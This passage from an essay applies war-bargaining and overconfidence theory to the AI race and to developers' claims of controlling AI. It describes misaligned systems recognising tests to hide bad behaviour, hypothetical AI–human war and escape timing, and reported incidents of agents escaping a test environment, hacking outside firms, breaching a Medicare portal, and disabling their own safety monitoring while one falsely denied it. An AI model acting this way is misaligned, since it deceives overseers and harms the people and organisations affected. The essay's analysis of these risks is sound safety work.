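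Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or greater awareness of testing explains the improvement. If training explains it, the newer models should also behave better in real use, but if awareness explains it, nobody knows how they will behave when they don't expect a test.

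A hypothetical example shows how this could make a developer overconfident. Suppose that one in five candidate systems is dangerously misaligned, that safe systems always pass the tests, and that developers release whatever passes. If the tests catch 90% of the misaligned systems, 2.4% of released systems will be misaligned. If the tests catch only 30%, because many misaligned systems recognise them, about 15% will be. A developer that thinks its tests catch 90% when they catch only 30% will be 98% sure that a released system is safe, when it should be 85% sure. Concealment and selection combine much as they did for the state that made a low offer and ended up fighting only strong opponents. More tests of the same kind won't help much if a misaligned system recognises them all.

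Developers can respond by making tests more realistic. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes a test setup that covers a limited range of scenarios, but none of the models tried could reliably tell its records from those of real use. Järviniemi and colleagues also advise evaluators to take bad behaviour in a test seriously even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Bad results are therefore stronger evidence than the good results on which a claim of control rests.

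When an AI system deceives its developer, all four causes of overconfidence apply, including concealment, which is absent in accidents. But a developer also has an advantage over any general. AISI could put the same model back into a copy of the same situation and watch what it did, whereas Germany could not rerun Stalin's decisions in 1941 to find out how many divisions he would send.

### Could people and AI systems strike a bargain?

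If some AI systems are opponents, theories of war might apply to them directly. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* argues that they do apply to future systems that have goals in conflict with ours, can predict and plan around others' decisions, and together are roughly as powerful as humanity. Fighting would destroy things that both sides want, so by Fearon's reasoning both should prefer a deal. Goldstein gives three reasons to expect the deal to fail.

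People and an AI system may disagree about who would win a conflict between them. Scores on AI tests don't translate into odds of victory, there has been no earlier war of this kind to learn from, and nobody can reliably predict what a system will do in new conditions. Goldstein considers the objection that the odds might be equally hard for both sides to estimate, so they could still agree on them. He replies that people and AI systems may analyse evidence very differently, that each side has reason to bluff, and that people are likely to be overconfident. Many people doubt that an AI system could ever be a real agent, or assume that it will always be docile, so in effect they put the human side's chance of victory at 100%.

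If a war would destroy 20% of whatever is in dispute, people who are certain of victory will insist on at least 80% in any bargain. That leaves at most 20% for the AI side, which will prefer to fight if it thinks its chance of winning is above 25%.

Another reason is the commitment problem that Powell describes. AI systems are likely to grow stronger, so people can't trust them to keep a deal they could later overturn. Goldstein adds that some of the most important disputes would be about power itself. If people and an AI system bargain over whether it may improve itself or whether people may switch it off, any concession changes who would win the next dispute. Rendall and colleagues describe the result as a security dilemma, in which each side may have reason to strike first even if both would rather cooperate.

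Goldstein's last reason concerns how wars stay limited. Enemies often stop at obvious boundaries, such as a coastline or the use of nuclear weapons, without a formal agreement, because each side expects the other to do the same. In his example, mutual restraint is worth 0.4 to each side and total war 0.1. A side that attacks without limit while the other holds back gets 0.3, and the other gets nothing. Restraint is then the better choice only if you think the other side is more than 50% likely to hold back too. That confidence may be hard to reach because AI systems have no civilians or cities for humans to spare in return, and their data centres may be inside human cities.

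Goldstein may well be right that such a conflict would be hard to settle. But his argument supports the inference from wars less than his paper's title suggests, because most of it doesn't involve overconfidence. He assumes that both sides act more or less rationally, and both the commitment problem and the missing boundaries can lead to war between well-calibrated parties. These problems are reasons to think that keeping control is difficult, which lowers the prior probability that a control claim is true, but they give no reason to think that the person making the claim has misjudged it. Only his point about human overconfidence does that, and he supports it with a plausible prediction about attitudes, not with data.

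The argument also applies only to some AI systems. Goldstein excludes systems much weaker than humanity, which pose little risk, and systems so much stronger that they would have no need to bargain. He thinks the range in between is wide. But faster growth in capabilities, which worsens the commitment problem, also moves AI systems out of the range where bargaining matters sooner. If growth is very fast, people may have little time to make a deal or to fight over one.

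It is also unclear who would be bargaining. Goldstein argues that AI systems wouldn't need a government of their own, since most modern wars are civil wars and loosely organised fighters can wage them. This addresses only the AI side. Humanity isn't a single party, and a government that is losing to a human rival might prefer to ally with AI systems rather than join other governments against them.

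Deception is a more basic problem for Fearon's bargaining theory, which assumes that states know they are in a dispute even when they misjudge each other's strength. A deceptive AI system could hide the dispute itself, so nobody would know to make it an offer. The theory also doesn't fit a system that exploits a flawed score, because that system isn't holding out for a better deal, and the remedy is to fix the score. The theory therefore fits only systems that openly pursue conflicting goals, and AISI's replays are far from showing such a system.

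### An opponent that its maker strengthens

Whatever makes an AI system more capable also makes it more dangerous if it turns out to be misaligned, whereas a country at war can build more tanks without giving its enemy more tanks. The nearest parallel in war is a government that arms an ally who later turns against it. But arming an ally is seldom the whole purpose of a war, while building more capable systems is the purpose of an AI race.

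Goldstein expects this growth in power for three reasons. AI models have improved fairly predictably as developers use more data and computing power. Some abilities have appeared suddenly. And AI systems increasingly help to improve AI systems, so each advance could speed up the next.

Evidence for the control claim therefore goes out of date. A general who has fought an enemy for a year has usually learned something about the enemy he will face next month, but a developer that has safely run one model for a year has learned about that model while its staff have been building a stronger one. The problem is worst when a model has been safe because it was weak. The evaluation group METR thought that the risk from Anthropic's models was low in July 2026 mainly because their capabilities were limited. Rendall and colleagues worry that early success could make companies and governments complacent,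 as they think decades without a nuclear war have done. That would be another case of slow correction, because each safe model would make people more confident about its successor while providing little evidence about it.

The main reply is that AI progress also improves the tools for controlling AI. When Anthropic searched its 481 million transcripts, a first scan picked out 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. One person spending a minute on each would have needed about 77 years of full-time work. More capable models may also be easier to train well. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

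What matters is which improves faster. If a system's capabilities grow by 50% a year and its developers' ability to check it grows by 30%, that ability will fall to about half its original level relative to the capabilities within five years. If the two rates are swapped, it will double. (Nobody can measure either of these on a single scale, so the figures only illustrate how a small difference adds up.)

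The reply is most convincing for accidents. A better model can read more transcripts and find more faults, and the faults won't adapt to it. The reply is weaker for gaming, because a lower rate of cheating is itself a score, and Google's training run shows that a score can improve while the behaviour gets worse. For deception, developers would rely on one AI system to report on another that may share its training and its flaws. They can measure part of the reviewing system's reliability by planting known problems and counting how many it reports, but it may recognise that this is also a test.

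Goldstein would limit how fast capabilities grow and spend more on measuring and understanding AI systems, so that the tools for this work have time to catch up. A developer in a race is less free to slow down alone than to increase that spending.

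## What changes when the loser can share the gains, and everyone can share the disaster?

Two states that go to war destroy part of what they are fighting over. In Fearon's example, the players spend a total of $40 fighting over $100. AI companies also spend heavily, but they create products, knowledge and income, some of which reach their rivals. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, Chinese patients will benefit from cures that American companies find. Economists call these effects on others spillovers, and they can also be harmful. An AI system that escaped its developer's control could hurt the winner of the race, the loser, and countries that never took part.

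When the loser can share the gains, rivals can both be right to be optimistic. If two governments each put their chance of winning a war at 70%, at least one of them is too optimistic, but two companies can both be right to put their chance of making money from AI at 70%, because neither has to beat the other. Similarly, a government that expects AI to make its country richer even if a rival develops it first isn't assuming that it will win the race. The record of lost wars is a poor guide to whether expectations like these are too optimistic.

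Developers can still be wrong for other reasons. In the 1840s British investors put huge sums into railways, and many of them lost most of their money while the country kept the tracks. When gains spill over to everyone else, the developer doesn't keep them. That is a minor problem for a developer who only hopes to do well, but a serious one for the claim that being first will bring a large and lasting advantage.

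### How AI knowledge spreads

Sometimes the leader gives its knowledge away. In 2017, Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models. OpenAI, then a small lab, used it to overtake Google. Companies also release whole models. Arbel and Tokson report that DeepSeek built smaller versions of R1 on top of Llama, an open model from the American company Meta. Meta then reportedly set up teams to work out how DeepSeek had made R1.

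A company can also learn from a model that its rival never meant to share. In distillation, developers train one model on another's outputs. They can send a rival's model many questions and use the answers as training data, without seeing its weights. According to Arbel and Tokson, Anthropic, which competes with all three companies, has documented such campaigns by DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, another Chinese company, involving more than 16 million exchanges through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, so each one might have passed for a busy customer. Arbel and Tokson also note that DeepSeek's V3 model repeatedly identifies itself as ChatGPT. This is weaker evidence, because the web contains a lot of text written by ChatGPT, and a model could pick up the name there.

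A rival may need to copy very little, as when DeepSeek followed OpenAI's o1 with R1 four months later. OpenAI kept its methods secret, but researchers had long suspected that the approach would work, and o1's release confirmed it. Competitors could then commit people and chips to it without worrying that it was a dead end. OpenAI could have hidden that the approach worked only by keeping o1 off the market and giving up the income.

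Theft is the remaining route. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) cites a five-level security scale on which AI companies generally reach level two or three. Only level five would stop a top-priority operation by a powerful state. The atomic bomb is a discouraging precedent. Spies passed an American design to Moscow, and the first Soviet bomb, a close copy, ended the American monopoly after four years.

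OpenAI itself expects models from around the world, including open ones, to approach today's frontier and become widely available.

### Leads that lasted

Some technologies don't spread like this. The United States had a stealth aircraft in service in 1983, and China had none until 2017. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. Such leads depend on factories and on skills that people learn on the job and can't easily write down.

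AI depends both on knowledge that leaks, such as its methods, and on knowledge that is hard to copy, such as how to make the chips. Arbel and Tokson think the reasoning model o1 moved the contest towards methods, where Chinese companies could innovate instead of being held back by their hardware. This may understate the importance of chips, because a reasoning model needs more computation for every answer. A company that copies the method still needs the hardware to run it for millions of customers.

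The best argument for a permanent lead is still that AI may soon improve itself. Arbel and Tokson doubt this argument because returns to research usually diminish and chips and electricity would eventually limit progress. They also expect competitors to catch up soon after the competitors' own systems start improving themselves.

That last point is less reassuring if AI progress speeds up, because the same delay then leaves a larger gap in capability. If the follower always stays four months behind and capabilities double every year, the leader's system is 26% more capable at any given time. If capabilities double every month, it is 16 times as capable. The evidence that AI speeds up its own development has grown since Arbel and Tokson wrote in May 2026. In June, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Anthropic disclosed that Claude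 was writing more than 80% of the company's internal code. It also warned that AI systems might soon be able to develop the next generation with little real human supervision.

A developer with a sixteenfold lead would still have to do something decisive with it in four months. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Fearon doubts that it could, at least against a country with nuclear weapons. (Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that matches people at nearly all mental work.) To be safe from retaliation, the leading state would have to destroy its rival's nuclear weapons in a first strike that it could never rehearse. If it built a perfect missile shield instead, the rival could smuggle bombs into its cities, as traffickers smuggle drugs. Fearon's argument covers conquest and blackmail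 over vital interests, but it doesn't rule out a large and lasting economic lead.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that progress fast enough to give a developer a decisive lead would also make it more likely to lose control of its AI. A developer that has lost control has no advantage over anybody. So in the scenario where a decisive advantage is most plausible, it depends heavily on the developer keeping control.

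Some people value a lead mainly because it would buy time for safety work. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, reads Anthropic's conduct as racing to the most capable AI it thinks it can control, then pausing to spend the lead on alignment research. But CA23 expects that lead to be less than a month. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, objects to a related bargain he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", in which governments remove safety rules to gain dominance in AI. Both bargains look worse as the lead gets shorter.

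What is known about copying and theft already makes the advantage claim less likely, even without the record of wars. The claim is most doubtful when it rests on a clever method, and less so when it rests on chips. Someone with good reason to expect very rapid AI self-improvement should also doubt it less, but then has more to explain about how the AI would be controlled.

### Is racing always the better choice?

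Many people who favour racing think of it as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out this view with illustrative numbers. If both sides hold back, each gets 3. If both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Racing is better against a rival that holds back (4 instead of 3) and against one that races (2 instead of 0), so both race and get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each by holding back.

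AI company staff describe their own position in similar terms. Axios reports that more than 1,200 of them signed a petition that called for an international framework to slow AI down and said no lab could ease off alone because of "intense competitive pressure".

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, think superintelligence is better described as a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does. In their example, each side's payoff is 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If one side races alone, it gets 2 and the other gets 0.

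They set the value of victory so low because the assumptions that make racing seem urgent also make winning dangerous. Racing to superintelligence is urgent only if the first system will bring a decisive military advantage. To bring that advantage, its abilities would have to leap ahead before other states could match it or intervene. A leap that fast would leave little time to develop ways of controlling the system, and a system that could defeat any army would be especially dangerous to lose control of. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) similarly argues that going fast isn't clearly good even for a selfish racer.

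With Katzke and Futerman's numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that its rival will too. They conclude that an agreement could work even if verification is far from perfect. They chose the numbers only to illustrate the structure, and if the numbers are wrong, this conclusion is too optimistic.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also revise the prisoner's dilemma, cutting the payoff for racing alone to 3 and for racing together to 1. They say this means racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But racing is still never worse than holding back, and it is better if the rival races, so a state with any doubt that its rival will hold back should race. Their case therefore depends on another of their claims, that a state that holds back makes its rival less likely to race.

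Opponents of an agreement reply that China would cheat. A paper from the National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American defence think tank, argues that American courts would enforce the rules at home while the Communist Party would ensure that nobody in China followed them. It compares this with Soviet conduct in the Cold War. The Soviet Union did break the biological weapons treaty, but it assumed that the Americans were cheating. In a trust dilemma, mistrust would lead a state to act this way.

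The kind of game that states are playing depends largely on how dangerous it is to win. According to the online essay *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, if a disaster is k times as bad as winning is good, racing against a rival that holds back is a mistake once the chance of disaster is above 1/(1 + k). That threshold is 50% if a disaster is as bad as winning is good, and 10% if it is nine times as bad. One reader objected that a leader might see fast development as the difference between dying of old age and living more or less forever. A leader with that hope could accept risks that make no sense for the country, and would also have a strong motive for wishful thinking.

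### When the loser gets something

The formula in that essay doesn't depend on what the loser gets, because nobody wins or loses if both sides hold back. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) assumes that one side will eventually build superintelligence even if both hold back, so the loser's share matters.

In their model, two states each choose to race or pause. A pausing state that wins does so safely. A racing state is faster, but if it wins, there is a 15% chance of losing control, and both states then suffer. Four things determine what they do:

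- The capability gap is how far one state is ahead.
- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0 to 1. A safe win is worth 1, and losing to a safe winner is worth 1 − W.
- The cost of lost control, C, falls on both states. If C is 2, a disaster is twice as bad as a safe win is good.
- Uncertainty, σ (sigma), sets how much luck matters compared with capability. Roussel and colleagues describe it as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible, although in their formulas one of the states always wins.

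These values determine which of four situations the states are in. In "Safe Harmony", disaster would be so bad that both pause. In "Preemption", which includes the prisoner's dilemma, both race, even if they know this may end in ruin, because each fears the other's victory more. In "Trust", each pauses if it expects the other to pause, and races if it doesn't.

The fourth situation, "Subversion", arises when one state is well ahead. The leader pauses because it will probably win anyway, and the laggard races because it has no other good chance of winning. For example, suppose σ is 0.1, the winner takes everything, C is 2, and the leader would win 88% of the time if both states paused. If only the laggard races, its chance of winning rises from 12% to 38%, so the laggard finds the risk worth taking.

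Suppose two equally capable states have σ = 0.1 and C = 1.2. A state that races while its rival pauses wins 82% of the time. If the winner takes everything, racing alone is worth 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15 × 1.2), or about 0.55. Pausing together gives each state an even chance of a safe win, worth 0.50, so each has a reason to break the pause.

If W falls to 0.7, losing to a safe winner is worth 0.3. This raises the value of racing alone only slightly, to 0.60, because a lone racer seldom loses. It raises the value of a joint pause to 0.65, because each state then loses half the time, so neither state now wants to race if the other is pausing. The table gives the other cases, calculated from the same formulas. Its last row shows how sure a state must be that its rival will pause before it should pause too.

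| | W = 1 | W = 0.7 | W = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Race while the rival pauses | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Both race | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Pause while the rival races | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.38 |
| Confidence needed to pause | Racing is always better | 73% | 40% |

The first column of the table is a prisoner's dilemma and the other two are trust dilemmas, so people who disagree about which game an AI race is may be disagreeing about how much the loser would get. A trust dilemma can still be hard to escape. At W = 0.7, a state needs to be 73% sure that its rival will cooperate, compared with 11% in Katzke and Futerman's example.

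More luck has a similar effect to a smaller W. If σ doubles to 0.2, a lone racer wins only 68% of the time, and a pause becomes stable even when the winner takes everything.

The model favors pausing in one respect, because it assumes that two states that pause still get superintelligence with no risk. A real pause might bring a long delay and leave some of the danger in place. Roussel and colleagues also treat C as a fact that both states know, though they acknowledge that real governments act on what they perceive. They chose the 15% risk after looking at surveys of AI researchers, whose results vary widely.

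Overconfidence about control can easily break such a pause. Take the case where W is 0.7 and racing makes a state no faster than before. Suppose the state underrates the risk of racing but doesn't overrate its chances of beating anyone, so its only mistake is about the control claim. If it puts the risk below about 12%, it will race against a pausing rival. At 5%, it expects racing alone to be worth 0.78, compared with 0.65 from a joint pause. At the correct figure of 15%, it would prefer the pause.

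Katzke and Futerman give an example of a decision that can go wrong in the same way. The United States thinks it has a 90% chance of controlling a superintelligence if it builds one, and that there is a 20% chance China will build one if America doesn't. If it regards losing control and losing to China as equally bad, it will build, because a 10% risk of losing control is better than a 20% risk of losing to China. But if an official's 90% should be discounted to 70%, the risk of losing control is 30%, and building is a mistake.

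### Profits come before the danger

A developer can collect its share of the gains for years before anyone learns whether it can control its most capable systems. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) shows how this delay can undo an agreement to go slowly. In its model, two countries earn something from AI in every round until one reaches AGI, and the shared harm from rushing comes only then.

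Suppose a country that speeds up alone would be 2 units worse off on balance once AGI arrives. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, the country will earn profits for nine rounds first, on average. An extra profit of 0.25 per round from speeding up then adds up to 2.25, which outweighs the loss. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* has a similar result for companies. In its model, they race when the market is above a certain size, even though reaching AGI has negative expected value. These countries and companies can race without being wrong about the danger, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

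Profits cause overconfidence when people take them as evidence of safety. The race experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han shows why this would be a mistake. At every level of risk, two players who both always chose Safe would each earn 1 unit per round, while two who both always chose Unsafe would each earn 2. Over a game of average length, including the prize, each player could expect 59 units if both always played Safe. If both always played Unsafe, each could expect 61 units when the maximum risk was 10%, but 27 at 60% and only 7 at 90%. If the players had seen only their earnings each round, and not the risk, they could not have told a game with a 10% maximum risk from one with a 90% maximum risk.

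Revenue is better evidence about failures that customers notice, because a model that often deletes people's files will lose business. But a misaligned system that behaves well until it is much more capable would earn as much as a safe one, so years of good sales should barely change anyone's estimate of the risk of this kind of misalignment.

Early success has misled people in wars too. In the six months after Pearl Harbor, Japan captured Malaya, the Philippines and the Dutch East Indies. Those victories were weak evidence about whether it could win a long war against the United States, which had far more factories. Japan's leaders attacked Midway in June 1942 and lost four aircraft carriers.

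The effect may well be stronger in AI, because so many people gain before the outcome is known. Axios reports that roughly 40% of the American stock market is tied to expectations about AI, and that a record one-third of the country's wealth is in those shares. Investors, employees and the governments that tax them all have a reason to hope the systems are under control, which makes wishful judgement more likely.

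Early profits also strengthen selection for confidence. A company that is very confident it can control its models will probably release them sooner, earn money sooner and raise more for the next ones. The most confident companies could then come to dominate the industry without any company becoming more confident, much as overconfident states took over the grid in Johnson, Weidmann and Cederman's simulation. A visible failure can have the opposite effect if customers leave.

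Incidents can also correct people when profits don't. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked at least two outside companies. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the incident the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and OpenAI paused some of its training. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) later quoted Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, as writing that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer.

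OpenAI could learn from that breach because the damage was limited. A developer can't count on every loss of control being so mild, so its confident claim that it can control its system deserves more credit if it is based on tests the system could have failed than on several profitable years.

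## What changes when there is no finish line and nobody surrenders?

A leader who starts a war out of overconfidence often learns within months that he was wrong. Stalin attacked Finland in November 1939 expecting to win within weeks, and set up a puppet government to run the country afterwards. The Finns destroyed whole Soviet divisions, and Stalin dropped the puppet government. In February 1940 his army broke through the main Finnish defences, and Finland's leaders realised they couldn't hold out. In March Finland signed a treaty giving up about a tenth of its territory but kept its independence.

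An AI race has no obvious equivalent of that treaty, or of the battles that led to it. If nothing takes their place, a mistaken belief about AI could last much longer than Stalin's did.

### How battles change minds

The political scientist R. Harrison Wagner argued in *Bargaining and War* (2000) that states fight partly to find out what would happen if they fought to the finish. Most wars end long before that, because both sides learn enough from a few battles to agree on terms. In *The Principle of Convergence in Wartime Negotiations* (2003), Slantchev added that battles are especially good evidence because neither side can fake them the way it can bluff in negotiations. The two sides settle once their expectations are close enough that they would learn nothing useful from more fighting. Powell's *Bargaining and Learning While Fighting* (2004) shows that states also learn from the offers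 an enemy turns down during a war, since a weak enemy will usually accept less than a strong one.

In the earlier example, two states each put their chance of winning at 70% and expected to lose 0.1 by fighting, so they could settle only if their estimates added up to 120% or less. Suppose both agree that the better army will win three out of four battles and eventually the war, but each thinks its own army is probably better.

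State A then loses a battle. This is three times as likely if B has the better army, so each side triples its odds that B does. A's estimate of its own odds of having the better army falls from 70:30 to 70:90, while B's estimate of its own odds rises from 70:30 to 210:30.

| | A's estimate of its own chance | B's estimate of its own chance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the war | 70% | 70% | 140% |
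| After A loses one battle | 44% | 88% | 131% |
| After A loses a second | 21% | 95% | 116% |

After two defeats, A will accept as little as 11% of the territory and B will insist on about 85%, so a deal is possible. If each army had won one battle, both estimates would have returned to 70%, and the states would be no closer to a settlement.

Some wars continue even after the likely outcome is clear. By the summer of 1951 neither side in Korea could expect to gain much more ground, but they fought for two more years, largely over whether prisoners had to go home against their will. The Allies kept fighting Germany in 1945, when the result was no longer in serious doubt, because they wouldn't trust any deal that left Hitler in power. Goemans (2000) also argues in *War and Punishment* that a leader who expects prison or death after even a small defeat has little to lose by risking a bigger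 one. So battles correct beliefs about who is winning, but leaders may have other reasons to keep fighting.

### Where would an AI race end?

The White House's action plan compares the AI race to the space race, which had a clear winning moment when Americans walked on the Moon. Arbel and Tokson think AI development will have no such moment, because each country will keep adding capabilities and the other will keep copying them. The only lasting military victory they can identify is to disable the rival permanently. A country could do that by conquering its rival, destroying its ability to do AI research and then monitoring it indefinitely, or threatening it with annihilation until it submitted. If officials have this in mind, Arbel and Tokson want them to say so, since few voters would guess that "winning the race" meant a war of domination.

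Colin Kahl, who ran policy at the Pentagon under President Biden, raises a different objection in *The Myth of the AI Race*, an essay for Foreign Affairs (Kahl, 2026). He argues that America and China are competing in several areas at once and that each may lead in some of them. American companies control roughly 70% of the world's AI computing power and Chinese companies around 10%, but China could still do better at selling cheap AI abroad and putting it into factories. Kahl expects "an asymmetric form of AI bipolarity", with no clear winner.

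*Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, an earlier essay by Kahl and Mitre, describes five races. In the first four, countries compete to invent the best models, to use AI in defence and intelligence, to use it throughout the economy, and to supply the chips, data centres and standards on which other countries rely. The fifth is a "race to the bottom" on safety, which both countries should want to avoid. Kahl and Mitre thought America had a narrow lead in the first race and a much less secure position in the others.

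Five races could still have one finish line if winning the first decided the rest. A superintelligence might design better weapons and factories than any rival could, or disable a rival's defences. Graylin's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* describes Washington's strategy as built around the view that whoever reaches artificial general intelligence first gains a permanent strategic advantage, then questions that view. Bessent's remark that there is "no day after tomorrow" if China wins makes sense only if something like that view is true.

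Arbel and Tokson accept that superintelligence could bring enormous advantages, but reply that building it before anyone knows how to align it would be "a race toward a brick wall". This is a good reason to doubt that the winner could control it, but it still implies that the race has an end. Their better reply, that competitors would catch up, depends on how long a lead lasts.

So there may be a finish line, but nobody knows where it is. Television audiences could watch the Moon landing, but there is no agreed test for superintelligence, so a country might announce it too early or reach it without noticing. The Trump administration has made the finish line slightly harder to identify by adopting "super intelligence" as its name for AI in general.

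### A victory nobody can score

People can mean very different things by winning an AI race. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* points out that for years, talk of such a race was at best ambiguous between a contest for world domination and ordinary economic competition. In 2020, for example, the House Armed Services Committee recommended that the United States focus on winning "the AI race".

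Suppose an official says today that America has a 90% chance of winning the AI race. Five years later, American companies have the best models, Chinese factories have the most robots, and half of the developing world relies on Chinese AI. The forecast was either very good or very bad, depending on whether this counts as a victory, and supporters and critics can each choose the answer they prefer. Historians also disagree about who won some wars, but a leader whose capital is under enemy occupation would find it hard to claim victory.

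Without a finish line or a surrender to settle who won, the remedy is to say in advance what would count as winning. Kahl and Mitre quote David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, as saying, "If 80 percent of the world uses the American tech stack, that's winning." Someone could check this if "uses" were defined. But Sacks set no date, and he counted 80% for China as losing, which leaves every outcome in between undecided.

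The rival claim is the easiest to make precise. For example, a forecaster could say that an American model will top a particular index at the end of 2030. To make the advantage claim precise, they would have to say how large the advantage will be and how long it will last.

The control claim fails if developers lose control of an AI system, but there is no date on which it has succeeded, because developers must also keep control of every later system. If each new generation of AI has a 98% chance of staying under control, the chance that twenty generations in a row will all stay under control is only 67%. With a finish line, developers would at least know how many generations they had to control. An official who is confident about the next model may therefore have much less reason to be confident about control in the long run.

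### Incidents instead of battles

Model releases largely replace battles as a test of the rival claim, since outsiders can evaluate a new model within days. For the control claim, the closest substitute is an incident in which an AI system does something its developer didn't intend.

By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). In June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the Australian government did not hear about it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

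*OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, 2026) covers two further cases that OpenAI described on 20 October. The agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said this might be "benign" over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation.

Incidents like these can correct some beliefs quickly. A developer that expected one such case a year would have to revise its estimate sharply after 19. The incidents also test the developer's monitoring and its willingness to report what it finds. A delay of three months could mean a company was slow to notice a breach or slow to disclose it, and in either case outsiders would trust its controls for longer than they should.

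Both armies usually know within days who won a battle, but a developer tends to hear about an incident before anyone else and has some choice about what to publish. In Slantchev's terms, a list of incidents is therefore more like an offer in a negotiation than a battle, because the side making it can shape it. A company's list may be short because its agents are safe or because it didn't look very hard for incidents. Judging OpenAI harshly for the length of its list also gives other companies a reason to publish less.

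It is even harder to use incidents to learn about systems more capable than the ones involved. Some people think control gets harder as AI improves, and others think the problems of 2026 are early ones that will pass. Both groups could have predicted a year full of incidents, so the incidents do little to settle which group is right. The number of incidents per unit of work would be more informative than the total. If agents did ten times as much work next year and caused only twice as many incidents, the rate would have fallen by 80%. That would favour the optimists, unless the newer agents had become better at avoiding detection.

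A record without a catastrophe is weak evidence too. If a developer has kept control of ten generations of AI, the risk of losing control could still be as high as 26% per generation, because at that rate ten safe generations in a row would happen about 5% of the time. This calculation assumes that all ten were equally dangerous, but the next one will probably be more capable than any of them.

People can learn even from a disaster if they get another chance. After losing Challenger, NASA redesigned the booster seals and resumed shuttle flights in 1988. Finland's leaders could still negotiate after their defences broke. But an AI developer might first get decisive evidence that it can't control its systems when it loses control of one, and it might have no way to regain control.

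If capabilities grow gradually, some systems may try to escape control and fail before any system could succeed, and developers could learn from those attempts. OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment in July and did limited damage, which is roughly the kind of warning that would be useful. But a system that plans ahead would have reason to wait until it expected to succeed, so the warnings would come mainly from systems that plan badly. Slow correction is therefore at least as serious a problem for the control claim as it is for a war leader, because a war leader usually loses a battle or two before he loses everything.

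### Stopping without losing ground

Being the first to stop fighting a war is dangerous. If an attacker halts, the enemy can regroup and counterattack, and if the attacker withdraws, it gives up what its soldiers died for. A developer that stops training a model mostly loses time, because it keeps its existing models, chips and staff.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes how the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. In August, OpenAI had announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and OpenAI's strongest models continually test the containment. A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The company also introduced safety cases, which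 are evidence-based arguments that a system is safe. It requires a review before staff can use a research model and another before release.

The September pause lasted eleven days, which would use up about an eighth of a developer's three-month lead over its nearest rival. If the same developer stopped for a year while its rivals carried on, it would end up about nine months behind. The September pause is good evidence that a company in a race can stop when it has a specific problem it knows how to fix, but much weaker evidence that a company would stop for a year without knowing what to fix.

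Pausing is easier when nobody has to surrender, because a company can stop without admitting defeat. Nobody has to admit having been wrong, either. The Kaiser lost his throne when Germany was defeated in 1918, whereas an AI company that falls behind can raise more money and predict that its next model will win. Companies sometimes run out of money, but that mainly shows that they misjudged their business, not the danger of their systems. A company close to bankruptcy might even gamble with safety, for much the same reason that the leaders Goemans describes gamble on a war they are losing.

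The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that on 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed a way to build stopping points into the race. AI companies would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability and raise them over time, but only after showing that they had adequate safeguards. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

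The companies would need a way to measure when a model had reached a limit. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the correct next word a probability of 25% every time, its perplexity is 4, and if it gives 50%, its perplexity is 2. More generally, when the model gives the correct words probabilities p₁ to pₙ, its perplexity is

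(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n),

so a better model has a lower perplexity.

Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also expected the measure to push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model better at tasks without making it better at predicting text. That would be unfortunate, because Rendall and colleagues worry that reinforcement learning can give a system unintended goals.

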